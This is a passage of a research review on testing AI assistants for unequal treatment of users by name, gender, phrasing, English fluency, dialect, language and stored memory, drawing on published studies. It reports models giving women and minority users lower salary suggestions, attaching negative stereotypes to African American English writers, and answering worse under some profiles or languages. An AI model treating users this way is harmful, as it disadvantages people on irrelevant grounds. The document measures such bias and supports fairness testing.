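Pay advice varied much more. The researchers asked the models what salary to request for junior and senior jobs in five fields in Denver, 30 times for each identity. Of 400 comparisons between identities, 111 were significant, whereas chance would produce about 20 at the usual 5% threshold. These comparisons included ethnicity and migrant status as well as sex. In the published charts, 12 of the 40 comparisons between men and women are significant, so the models often gave the two sexes similar figures. The largest contrast was between combined identities, with a "male Asian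 expatriate" receiving significantly higher suggestions than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 cases.

The knowledge and pay tests differ in more than subject. In the knowledge test the identity was the model's, while in the pay test it was the user's. A multiple-choice question also has one correct answer, which leaves little room for a stereotype to affect the response, whereas a reasonable opening salary could fall anywhere within a wide range. Still, the results show that equal scores on a knowledge test don't guarantee fair career advice.

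The gap in pay advice was about $1,000 in 2024 and reached $15,915 in one model in 2026, but the jobs, questions and models all differed, so these figures don't show that the advice became more biased. Names also don't change every kind of answer. Vohra and Ravikiran tested decisions about hiring, lending and medical triage with applications that differed only by name, and none of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*. Whether they asked the model to rate people or rank them mattered about as much as the names did. They tested decisions rather than advice, so their result doesn't contradict the pay gaps, but it is a reason to try more than one answer format before trusting the size of any gap.

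### The $280,000 and $400,000 answers

Many people first heard of this research through one example. The Next Web's *ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (2025) reported that OpenAI's o3 model had advised a woman to request a salary of $280,000 and a man, in an otherwise identical prompt, to request $400,000. The article showed screenshots of the two answers and credited them to Ivan Yamshchikov, who co-wrote *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*.

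The screenshots show that o3 could give answers $120,000 apart to prompts that differed only in gender. They cannot show that the difference was typical or that gender caused it, since o3 might have given the same man two answers just as far apart. The paper's own data do not include o3.

The Birchtree blog post *Another good study with questionable reporting on LLMs* describes repeating the experiment by entering the same prompt into o3 once for each gender. This time the woman got the higher figure. The blogger rightly did not take this as evidence against the study, since neither this pair of answers nor the first proves much.

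Suppose, for illustration, that o3's suggestions for one unchanged prompt have a standard deviation of $40,000. The difference between two suggestions then has a standard deviation of about $57,000 (40,000 × √2), and roughly one pair in 30 will be at least $120,000 apart by chance. Anyone who tried a few dozen pairs could expect to find a gap that large.

The blogger's original prompt had demanded only a number. When the blogger changed it to ask for an explanation, o3 advised the woman to open 5–10% above the local 75th percentile to offset the gender pay gap. One answer is weak evidence of how o3 behaves in general, but testers should allow explanations in at least some of their prompts, because few real users forbid them.

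### How OpenAI replayed its users' chats

All these tests used questions that researchers had written. Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI instead started with real requests to ChatGPT. Their main collection contained 1.1 million English requests that paying users had sent between late 2023 and early January 2024. They sorted the requests into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code, with up to 20,000 per task.

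The researchers replayed each request as if the user had a different name. They put a name such as Ashley or Anthony where ChatGPT would normally store it, either in its memory or in the user's custom instructions, and generated new answers. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have led the user to write a different second message. They also removed the small number of requests that revealed the user's name, gender or race, because those details would have conflicted with the new name.

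Because there were so many answers to compare, some of them from private chats, the researchers used GPT-4o as a grader. They gave it the request and two answers, one written for a woman and one for a man, without saying which was which. GPT-4o had to decide whether it would be a harmful stereotype to give the first answer to a woman and the second to a man, whether the reverse would be, or neither. The researchers instructed it to choose "neither" for minor differences. It graded each pair twice, once in each order.

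The researchers had to hide the genders from the grader. When the grader could see them, it classified almost any difference as a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after the researchers swapped the labels. For the same reason, they replaced any name in an answer with a neutral placeholder.

The final score was the rate of harmful stereotypes minus the rate of reversed ones, which removes differences due to chance. If names had made no difference, the two rates should have been about equal. For GPT-4o mini, reversed stereotypes were about a tenth as common as harmful ones, so the names did affect some answers.

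But they were rare, with a rate below 0.1% across a random sample of chats in every model tested. Open-ended tasks had higher rates, and GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% when writing stories, but the five newer models stayed below 1% on every task. Ratings of accuracy, clarity and other aspects of quality did not differ significantly by gender or race. OpenAI said in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) that it had made the method part of its standard evaluations.

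These rates are only as reliable as the grader, GPT-4o. People judged about 50 pairs of answers for gender stereotypes, with 40 people per pair, and their average ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's. For stereotypes about Hispanic users the correlation was only 0.34, so the low rates for race are much less certain than those for gender.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to describe differences that were not necessarily harmful. For career advice from GPT-4o mini, it rated the answer for the woman as friendlier in 53.5% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. It rated the answer for the man as more detailed and more likely to discuss long-term planning in 51.7%. Because these differences are small and people's ratings of such features often differed from GPT-4o's, they are better treated as ideas for further tests than as findings.

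### Why a low average can hide a large pay gap

A rate below 0.1% seems hard to reconcile with a gap of thousands of dollars, but the two figures measure different things.

An average over all chats gives little weight to any one subject. Suppose one chat in 200 asks what salary to request, and the grader finds a harmful stereotype in 10% of those chats and none anywhere else. The overall rate would be 0.05%, which sounds negligible even though one pay question in ten is affected. Eloundou and colleagues divided the chats into tasks because broad averages can hide problems like this. Their employment tasks include career advice, cover letters and interview preparation, but there is no separate task for negotiating pay, so we can't tell from their results how ChatGPT handled it.

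The grader also counted stereotypes and did not compare dollar amounts. If an assistant tells a woman to ask for $150,000 and a man to ask for $155,000, a grader told to overlook minor differences may well choose "neither", and quality ratings of the two answers would probably be identical. If this happened in every pair, the measured rate of harmful stereotypes would be zero even though the average gap was $5,000. Testers can detect such a gap only by recording the recommended figures and averaging them for each group.

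The studies also used different cues and models. OpenAI's study put the name in the assistant's memory or custom instructions, while the second study by Born and colleagues gave the candidate both a name and pronouns. OpenAI tested models from 2024 and earlier, and Born and colleagues tested later models from four developers. Both results can therefore be correct, but neither necessarily applies to the other study's cues and models.

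Messages about pay make up a small share of chats, but they still involve many people. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026), Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about pay and earnings in January and February 2026. About a quarter were calculations, such as converting an hourly wage into a yearly one, where a user's gender is unlikely to affect the answer. But about 30%, or almost 900,000 messages a day, were about the pay for a specific role, sometimes at a particular company.

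In the same report, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 could closely match official national pay figures for different occupations. This accuracy doesn't rule out unequal advice, because an assistant could match the national average for an occupation overall while suggesting pay 2% above that average to men and 2% below it to women.

Name tests also miss any unequal treatment based on writing style, as Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge, and phrasing can affect an answer more than a name does.

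## Testing whether phrasing, fluency, dialect and language change the help given

Van Koevering and Field changed the wording of requests and kept the task fixed, whereas the name tests kept the wording fixed and changed who the employee seemed to be. They used 427 real requests, of which 200 were for emails, 200 for job applications and 27 for resignation letters. GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. The softened version had more of the hedges and other habits that are more common in women's writing, and the direct version had fewer. For example, when one user wanted a cover letter for a British tourist visa, the softened request began "Could you possibly help us out" and the direct one began "Write a cover letter".

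GPT-4, Gemma 2 27B, Mistral 7B and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answered both versions. Van Koevering and Field scored the answers on six measures of complexity, including length, average word length, variety of words and two standard readability formulas. They also measured politeness, confidence and formality, calculating formality from the balance between noun-like and verb-like words.

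GPT-4's average scores show how much plainer and less formal its answers to softened requests were. The softened version comes first:

| Document | Reading ease | School grade level | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 53.0 / 51.4 | 9.6 / 9.9 | 60.2 / 63.1 |
| Job application | 34.3 / 30.7 | 13.3 / 13.7 | 66.0 / 67.7 |
| Resignation letter | 49.5 / 47.6 | 11.0 / 11.5 | 59.7 / 61.0 |

A higher reading-ease score means easier text, and the grade level estimates the years of US schooling a reader needs. The first two columns come from a follow-up experiment that also varied names.

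The gaps are small, and the job applications differ by less than half a school year in grade level. The gaps are statistically significant for emails and job applications but mostly not for resignation letters, of which there were too few to detect a small effect. Van Koevering and Field describe the formality gap in resignation letters as significant, but their table does not mark it as such. The other three models' emails followed a similar pattern, but Mistral's job applications hardly differed. The effect on length is doubtful because GPT-4 wrote significantly shorter emails for softened requests in the first experiment but not in the follow-up.

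The politeness and confidence of GPT-4's writing did not differ significantly between softened and direct requests in any type of document. The politeness result is surprising because the softened requests contained 7 to 60 times as many polite expressions as the direct ones. GPT-4 seems to have matched its politeness to the type of document, whatever the tone of the request. Confidence scores were, if anything, slightly higher after softened requests, although the emails and job applications GPT-4 wrote in response contained more hedges.

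In the follow-up experiment, Van Koevering and Field added an instruction to sign off with a common woman's or man's name. The name didn't significantly affect any measure of complexity, but the phrasing again did. This is compatible with the pay gaps that Born and colleagues found with names and pronouns, since a name could change the salary an assistant recommends without changing the reading level of a letter. However, an employer who tests an assistant's writing help only by swapping names could find no difference and miss the effect of phrasing.

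### Copying the request or judging the writer

Phrasing could change an answer in several ways. The model might misinterpret the request. It might interpret the request correctly but copy the writer's style, which researchers call mirroring. Or it might infer something about the writer, such as that she is a woman or holds a junior post, and adjust its answer to fit. The writer gets a plainer letter in all three cases, but only the last involves a judgement about her.

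Misunderstanding probably explains little here, since the softened requests asked for the same ordinary documents. Van Koevering and Field focused on mirroring and tested for it in two ways, using GPT-4. The first was the comparison described earlier, in which the complexity of a request usually predicted the complexity of the answer only weakly. Longer requests even tended to get shorter answers, the opposite of what mirroring would produce. A request's formality accounted for at most 8% of the variation in the answer's formality.

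They then counted how many of the softening habits reappeared in GPT-4's writing. Softened requests for emails averaged 9.0 hedges and direct requests 3.3, but the emails GPT-4 wrote in response averaged 1.5 and 1.0, respectively. Expressive adjectives carried over to a similar extent. In resignation letters, none of the habits carried over significantly, perhaps because the form is so conventional. Where the habits reappeared, they explained only part of the difference in complexity, and only on a few measures.

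Van Koevering and Field conclude that mirroring cannot account for their results, which is probably right for length but less well supported for readability. In job applications, requests that were easier to read got answers that were easier to read, and this explained 25% of the variation in the answers' readability. Most of the rest presumably comes from the jobs themselves, since a letter for a sailing instructor will differ from one for an accountant however the user asks. The gap between softened and direct versions is small by comparison, so mirroring could explain the whole gap even if it explains little of the overall variation. A stricter test would compare softened and direct requests that were equally easy to read.

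There is little direct evidence that the models inferred from the softened wording that the writers were women. Van Koevering and Field trained probes on the small Llama model that told the two versions apart with 98.8% accuracy, but women's sign-off names from men's with only 71.7%. Both signals were clearest in the same layer, one of the 28 successive steps in which the model processes text. The researchers suggest that the model may use register as a stand-in for gender, but they also describe the two signals as largely separate within that layer. That would be odd if the model treated a hedge and a woman's name as evidence of the same thing.

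The softened phrasing may also have changed what the user seemed to want, since "Let's compose an email together" invites a conversation. In an example that Van Koevering and Field print, the model says it would be happy to help and proposes a basic structure before it starts the draft. Such sentences are less formal than a business email. If the measures included them, part of the gap comes from the chat around the draft and would disappear when the user copied out only the email.

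### Whether a plainer answer is a worse one

Many style guides recommend plain writing, and a colleague may prefer an email that is easier to read. Softer wording may still have disadvantaged the writers who received it if their readers favour formality, as recruiters might in job applications.

Van Koevering and Field made only a preliminary check of how readers might react. They showed GPT-4 105 pairs of its own documents, mostly job applications, and asked about the writers. It rated the writer of the direct version more competent in 25 pairs and the writer of the softened version more competent in 11, with 67 ties. Results for intelligence were similar, while those for seniority and power were closer to even. This suggests the softened version carries a slight disadvantage at most, but the evidence is a model's ratings of its own writing, and nobody has yet shown these letters to recruiters.

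The rewritten requests also exaggerate how people write. Human raters scored real requests at 4.37 out of 5 for realism, the direct versions at 4.33 and the softened versions at 3.35. In WildChat, the collection of real chats the requests came from, hedges appeared in about 5% of prompts written in full sentences and tag questions in fewer than 1%. An ordinary woman's request would contain far fewer of these habits than a softened one, so they would probably affect the answer less. Each rewrite also changed several habits at once, so we cannot tell which mattered.

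All four models date from 2024 or earlier. The experiment is good evidence that phrasing could change the help these models gave, but employers shouldn't assume that current assistants respond in the same way or to the same extent. Asking men and women to request the same document in their own words would be more realistic, though the requests would then differ in content as well as style.

### Writing in a second language

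Limited fluency can affect a request more than a few hedges do, because the writer may struggle to say what they want. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) tested how much this matters with a dataset called FABLE. They took Chinese requests that real users had sent to chatbots and had a model translate each into English at several controlled levels of fluency. This produced 190,911 English requests for writing tasks such as emails, summaries and edits.

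They controlled five aspects of fluency from a standard scheme for marking English learners' essays: content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics (spelling, punctuation and layout). Each ran from level 1, very poor, to level 4, excellent. One request at the lowest level included the words "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". At the highest level, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Human raters gave a sample of 100 translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

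Zhou and colleagues sent 5,000 of the requests to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Another model rated the overall quality of the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers gave it a fluent translation of each request, so clumsy English in the request could not directly influence its rating. They also checked whether weaknesses in a request reappeared in the answer, and compared pairs of requests with closely matched meanings. Most results from these two tests came from only three models.

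| Aspect of the request | Does a weakness reappear in the answer? | Does it lower quality across 34 models? | Does it lower quality in matched pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Yes | Yes, more strongly | Yes |
| Organisation | Yes | Not tested separately | Hardly at all |
| Vocabulary | Yes | Yes, less strongly | Yes |
| Grammar | No | Yes, less strongly | No |
| Mechanics | No | Yes, more strongly | Yes |

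The models rarely copied spelling mistakes, but they did copy thin vocabulary and weak organisation. This is probably because a word usually has only one correct spelling, which appears in nearly all the text a model has learned from, so a few errors in a request are not enough to change what the model predicts. A letter can be organised and worded in many acceptable ways, and the request makes some of them more likely than others. If an employee lists three loosely connected points in simple words, a letter that follows the same order in similar words is still plausible.

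Requests with weak mechanics received lower-quality answers, apparently because they were harder to understand, even though the errors themselves did not reappear in the answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that content and mechanics affect how clear a request is, whereas better grammar or richer vocabulary adds little once the meaning is clear. An employee may therefore receive a letter in faultless English that does not quite do what they asked, which is harder to notice than a spelling mistake.

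Across the 34 models, quality fell by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each level of fluency lost on one aspect. If two employees ask for the same email, but one writes the request three levels lower on a single aspect (the full distance from excellent to very poor), that employee's email is expected to score 0.12 to 0.42 points lower. If the fluent employee's email scored 4, or "good", the other would score between 3.58 and 3.88. By the same estimates, a model ten times as large scores about 0.21 points higher, so the larger loss is comparable to using a model a hundredth of the size.

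Few people are weak in only one respect. If the losses add up, someone one level lower on all four aspects in the main test would lose between 0.26 and 0.46 points. Zhou and colleagues left organisation out of that test because it overlapped too much with the other scores for them to estimate its effect separately. In the matched pairs, where they did include it, its effect was close to zero. The models copied weak organisation, but there is no good evidence that this made their answers worse overall.

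The estimate for content also needs care because, at the lowest level, the translating model was told to make the ideas vague or even off-topic, so some requests may have lost details as well as fluency. The rating model was given the full request and could mark an answer down for omitting something that the answering model never received. Employees with limited English may well leave out details, so they could really get worse answers, but a fluent employee who wrote an equally vague request would get them too. The rating model was also an imperfect judge, as its scores had a correlation of 0.55 with those of human raters.

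Misunderstanding and copying are enough to explain these results, which don't suggest that the models judged people less favorably for writing poor English. An employee is therefore better off sending a clear request with mistakes in it than a polished one that leaves out what the email should achieve. Writing the request in their first language might avoid the problem, but later tests show that it can create others.

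### Dialect and understanding

Dialects follow consistent rules of grammar, so a feature such as "She always studying" in African American English is not an error. But a model that has seen less text in a dialect may interpret it less accurately. Testers can measure this by asking multiple-choice questions about general knowledge in different dialects, because the correct answer is the same whoever asks.

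*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether dialect affects the accuracy of three models, Gemma 2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini. The researchers took three sets of questions and used software to apply the grammar of six varieties of English to each question, leaving the possible answers unchanged. Depending on the question set, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 percentage points in African American English and by 1.6 to 3.1 points in Singaporean English. On a set of yes-or-no questions, it answered 87.7% correctly in standard American English and 85.8% in African American English.

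Pan and colleagues also report losses of around 20%, but only among questions that a model had first answered correctly in standard English. This figure is easy to misread because it doesn't count the correct answers a model gained. On the hardest questions, Gemma 2B answered 34.1% correctly in both standard and Singaporean English. Yet in the Singaporean version it missed 21.6% of the questions it had answered correctly in standard English, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. The questions have four options, so guessing alone would give 25%, and many of its original correct answers were probably lucky. Some of the apparent loss therefore comes from a weak model changing its guesses when the wording changes.

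The smaller losses are probably real, since they appeared for nearly every dialect and model. A few grammar rules caused many of them. The most damaging were using "it" in place of "there" (as in "It's a problem with the printer"), leaving out "is" or "are" before a noun, and using "y'all". On questions where one of these rules applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the lost accuracy. We would expect this if the models had trouble parsing particular constructions. If they were responding to the speaker's identity, the losses should have been spread more evenly across the dialect's recognisable features.

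Losses could be larger for real dialect speakers. Pan and colleagues cite research in which models did worse on text people had written in African American English than on text the software had converted. Losses could also be smaller, because speakers may use fewer dialect features when they type a factual question. An accuracy test is also a poor measure of open-ended help, where a model that slightly misreads a request can still give useful advice.

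### Dialect and judgements about the writer

Testers can check whether a model judges people by their dialect by asking it about the writer of a text instead of the text's subject. The best-known experiment of this kind is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested are old. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and describe the speakers. They gave 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race.

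When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the traits the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, but the strongest associations were all negative when the models saw only text in African American English. Those associations were less favourable than any psychologists had recorded among Americans in a series of studies going back to 1933. Training with human feedback had made the models' open statements about African Americans more positive without removing the hidden associations.

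The same prejudice affected which jobs the models matched to each speaker. They tended to match speakers of African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and were least likely to match them with jobs that require a degree, such as psychologist, professor and economist. They also associated the dialect with singing and comedy jobs, in line with an old stereotype about Black people.

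Hofmann and colleagues tested whether the models were reacting to unfamiliar or messy text in general. They repeated the tests with other dialects, including Appalachian English, and with text containing random errors. Neither produced the same pattern strongly enough to explain the results. Poor understanding alone could make a model less confident about a speaker, but it would not explain why the model produced one particular set of racial stereotypes.

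Newer models still rate writers of African American English lower. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions about 15 self-introductions and 20 messages, written in both dialects. On average, they rated writers of African American English as educated 69 percentage points less often, as hireable 31 points less often, and as intelligent 18 points less often.

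The models also classed far fewer of the dialect texts as professional in tone, but this is weaker evidence of prejudice. Many workplaces expect standard English, however arbitrary that convention may be, and a model could be reporting the convention accurately. The judgements of intelligence are stronger evidence, because grammar is no guide to intelligence when two texts say the same thing. On intelligence, 16 of the 19 models favoured the standard version, although the difference was statistically significant in only 11.

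In Törnberg's separate experiment on names, all 19 models rated people with Black names slightly more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points. A test that changed only the name would have suggested that the models were fair to Black applicants, or even favoured them, and would have missed the strong penalty the same models gave the dialect.

A model that makes such judgements when asked may not act on them when a dialect speaker asks for help. It seems most likely to do so when giving career advice, because suggesting a job requires some idea of what would suit the person. In a small experiment, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences and asked what job each speaker might have. The models more often suggested musician or construction worker for African American English,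 and teacher, counsellor or journalist for standard English. Their answers about whether the speaker was likely to get into trouble barely differed between the two. Researchers have yet to run a paired test in which employees with the same qualifications ask for career advice in each dialect.

Models do not usually imitate dialect. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026), models continuing conversations in African American English overwhelmingly replied in mainstream American English. This may suit an employee who wants a formal email, but one writing to friends at work may have to rewrite the message. Asking for the dialect isn't a reliable solution. The same paper cites earlier research in which models instructed to imitate a user's variety of English understood the user less well and were especially prone to stereotypes.

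### Asking in another language

Employees who are more comfortable in Hindi or Spanish can avoid the problems of imperfect English by using their preferred language throughout. But the answers may then be less informed or less well expressed, because models are trained on much more text in English than in any other language.

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) tested whether the language of a request affects the quality of the answer. They wrote 20 general requests for advice on topics such as business, education and health, translated each from English into five languages, and collected 10 answers per language from each of five small or medium-sized models. Another model rated the answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. All five models did best in English.

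The rating model might have scored answers higher just because they were in English. To check, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher, even after translation into Hindi, so the difference lay in what the answers said. Training can reduce this difference. Two of the models were versions of the same Mistral model, and the one adapted for Indian users did better in Hindi than the other.

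Omissions are easier to see in answers to factual questions. In *Facts Do Care About Your Language*, Berman, Kansal and Liu (2025) put 54 school-level questions to two sizes of Llama 3.1. They had bilingual people count how many essential terms each answer contained, such as "sunlight" in an explanation of photosynthesis. The larger model included 97% of them in English, 87% in Farsi, 77% in Hindi and 69% in Hebrew. The smaller model included 94% in English but only 51% in Hindi and 27% in Hebrew. A company that runs a small model to save money may hardly notice a drop in quality in English, while staff who use it in Hebrew get much worse answers.

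Some of these gaps could come from shorter answers rather than missing knowledge, since a correct answer can leave out a term. But the raters also found more errors in Hebrew, especially from the smaller model. Both models are now old, and larger ones have probably narrowed the gap for widely spoken languages. An employer with staff in several countries should still measure quality in each language they use, because a good result in English doesn't guarantee one in the others.

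Language can also change the advice itself. When Jain and Chopra translated all the answers back into English, a model could usually tell from the cultural context which language they had come from, although none of the questions mentioned a culture. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, looked for differences in what the advice told people to do. They took 600 questions from an online forum about personal conflicts, 150 of them about work, and translated them into 12 languages. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to choose between three responses to each conflict:

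| Recommended response | Question in English | Question in another language |
|---|---|---|
| Confront the person or go to someone in authority | 34.1% | 28.8% |
| Redirect, for example by seeking a compromise or a mediator | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Withdraw or avoid the person | 13.9% | 13.5% |

On these averages, if 100 employees asked about a conflict like these in English and 100 asked in other languages, about five more of those asking in English would be advised to confront the problem directly. The difference could matter for a complaint about unpaid overtime or a colleague who takes credit for their work. But directness has different consequences in different workplaces, and Won and Hu do not claim to know which advice is better. They caution that their results describe models and are not evidence about how speakers of these languages behave.

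Part of the difference may come from the translation. Won and Hu used a fairly small translation model, and the Japanese versions especially sometimes strayed from the original. A slightly milder description of a conflict would naturally lead to milder advice. When the models answered in English while playing a native speaker of each language, they recommended confrontation 32.3% of the time, closer to the English figure. So the shift came more from working in the other language than from being labeled a native speaker of it, although the label described the model's role and not the user.

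The language in which an employee asks about rights at work can determine which country's law the answer describes. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) sent seven models 60 short questions in English and Chinese on subjects such as unemployment insurance, tax and protection against discrimination, without naming a country. Without further instructions, the models developed in the United States assumed US rules in 29% of their English answers and Chinese rules in 43% of their Chinese answers. The models developed in China assumed Chinese rules in 62% of their Chinese answers and 8% of their English answers.

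Many of the remaining answers compared several countries or stayed general, which is safer when the country is unknown. The models mostly stopped doing this when Wang and Suresh told them to give only one answer. Across all seven models, 74.5% of the English answers then assumed US rules and 53.3% of the Chinese answers assumed Chinese rules. Workplace tools often require brief answers, so this instruction resembles some real use. A Chinese-speaking employee in Canada could be told about a benefit she cannot claim, and her English-speaking colleague could be told about US law that is just as irrelevant.

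Here the model has inferred where the person asking lives from the language she uses. It has not misunderstood her question or judged her unfavourably. Wang and Suresh recommend that assistants ask for the user's location or state which country an answer covers. Testers can add the country to both versions of a question and run them again. If the answers then agree, a wrong guess about location caused the difference. If the answer in one language is still thinner or less accurate, the model is probably worse in that language, and naming the country will not help.

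## Testing whether stored history changes the answer

Two colleagues can ask the same question in the same words and get different advice, because an assistant with memory also draws on what each of them told it weeks or months earlier. A tester who examines only the current message will miss the information that led to the difference.

### How an old detail enters a new prompt

A language model retains nothing from one chat to the next, so an old detail can affect a new answer only if the software around the model saves it as text and later adds that text to a prompt.

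An employee can ask an assistant to store a detail ("remember that I report to Priya"), or the system can choose details by itself. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can use saved memories, past chats, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a shift away from explicit requests. The first version of ChatGPT's memory, in 2024, relied mostly on strong cues such as "remember". Since 2025 a background process has also searched past chats for useful context, and the 2026 version updates its notes as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves individual topics as the user chats, including the user's role and the people in their life.

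The simplest way to use these notes is to put all of them in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's message. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual design in current assistants, based partly on system prompts that users have extracted. The main alternative is retrieval, in which software compares the new question with the stored passages and adds only the few closest in meaning. But a passage can be close in meaning without being relevant. For example, a question about a manager might retrieve an old chat about a manager's late meetings and the childcare problems they caused.

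### What ChatGPT had stored about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had requested under EU privacy law and donated. The data included 2,050 memory entries, belonging to 65 of the users. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message with a phrase such as "remember" or "note that". A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but it would have to miss a great many for users to have requested most of the entries.

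About 28% of the entries contained personal data as EU law defines it, and 7% contained data in categories the law specially protects, most often health. About 52% described the user's state of mind, such as their goals, beliefs or emotions. One recorded a fear of failure over major career decisions. These shares are approximate because GPT-4o classified the entries, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time. The sample was 72.5% male, and the entries came from the older system of saved notes.

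Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, but an accurate entry can still be irrelevant to the next question. Developers do exclude some subjects. Claude, for example, does not save topics such as health, race, religion or gender identity by default. Even so, an entry about a husband and two small children could lead a model to infer the user's gender and approximate age.

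### Separating relevant details from irrelevant ones

Testers can check for unequal treatment by asking the same question under several stored histories. Some differences in the answers will be justified, so testers need to decide which details of the histories are relevant before they see any answers.

Suppose an employee writes: "My manager has taken me off a project I led for a year and won't tell me why. What should I do?" The testers could vary these details:

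| Stored detail | Comparison | Relevant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a complaint against this manager in March | Filed a complaint against a phone company in March | Yes | The manager may be retaliating |
| Has complained about three landlords | Has praised three landlords | No | Those disputes have no bearing on this one |
| Has two small children | Has no children | No | She did not ask about hours, leave or resigning |
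| Parents were cleaners | Parents were surgeons | No | Her options at work are the same |

The labels apply only to this question. Children could become relevant if she asked whether she could afford to resign, or if she had lost the project on returning from parental leave. Several people should therefore label the details independently and set aside any they disagree about. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) did something similar with two tests of emotional understanding. They asked nine annotators whether people from different backgrounds might reasonably give different answers to each question. They dropped any question for which at least 20% of the judgements were yes, which removed nine questions from each test.

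Each history should also contain the same neutral notes, perhaps ten, since a real memory rarely holds a single fact. Testers then change one detail at a time. As with pronouns, they should compare "two small children" with "no children" rather than with a history that doesn't mention children.

They can then sort the answers by their first recommendation, such as talking to the manager, going to human resources (HR), waiting or looking for another job. Imagine that the assistant recommends HR first in 60 of 200 answers when the employee has no children, but in only 36 of 200 when she has two. That is 30% against 18%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is:

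√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 200 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.042, or about 4 points

A gap almost three times its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance, and it counts as a fault in the assistant because the testers had marked having children as irrelevant. Testers should count passing mentions of children separately, because a line such as "As a busy parent, you may find this stressful" is unnecessary but does less harm than steering the employee away from a complaint.

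The complaint in March should change the answer, because an assistant that ignores it could fail to warn her about retaliation. Testers should therefore report when an assistant misses relevant details, as well as when irrelevant ones change its answer.

Writing the notes directly into the system prompt is easiest, but it skips the stages that determine what a real product saves and when it uses those details. Testing those stages requires separate accounts, and getting a detail saved can be hard. When Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their test opinions to ChatGPT up to ten times, it saved none of them. It saved the first only after eight messages of discussion, and then saved two others immediately.

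For comparison, testers also need answers produced without memory. Claude's users can turn memory off for a single chat before their first message, and ChatGPT offers an unpersonalised temporary chat. Reading the list of stored details cannot replace this comparison, because OpenAI warns that its memory summary can omit details and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it.

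### The same emotional scene under different profiles

Fang and colleagues used questions whose correct answer should not depend on the user. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model must choose what he most likely feels (joy). The researchers took 30 personas and wrote an advantaged and a disadvantaged version of each. One historian, for instance, holds an endowed chair at an Ivy League university, while his counterpart teaches part-time at three community colleges. They put each profile in the system prompt and tested 15 models from 2024 and 2025. These are some of the scores, as percentages of correct answers:

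| Model | No profile | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9 | 80.1 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9 | 81.6 | 76.6 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9 | 64.9 | 62.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6 | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 | 58.7 | 65.6 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6 | 69.9 | 69.5 |

In 11 of the 15 models, both kinds of profile changed the score significantly, nearly always for the worse. Six models did significantly better with advantaged users than with disadvantaged ones, one (Qwen2.5 7B) did the reverse, and the other eight showed no significant difference.

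For several models, having any profile mattered more than whose profile it was. Llama 3.2 90B lost at least 20 points with either kind of profile, while the gap between the two kinds was under 3 points. Most of that loss would therefore affect everyone who uses memory. The exact loss is uncertain because only 33 questions remained after screening, so a single answer changes the score without a profile by 3 points. The gap between profiles is better supported because it is averaged over 30 pairs. However, many of the paired profiles differed in race and gender as well as wealth, so the gap does not isolate the effect of social class.

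Another experiment was closer to workplace advice. The user described a difficulty in the first person, such as anxiety about a presentation, and the model chose among four responses that experts had ranked. The 81 profiles covered every combination of three ages, three genders, three religions and three races. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose significantly worse responses for women than for men, although the gap was about a third as large when the model reasoned step by step first. DeepSeek-R1 chose slightly better responses for women, but the difference was not significant. Compared with men, non-binary users got better responses from DeepSeek-R1 and worse ones from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning.

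### Fewer useful options

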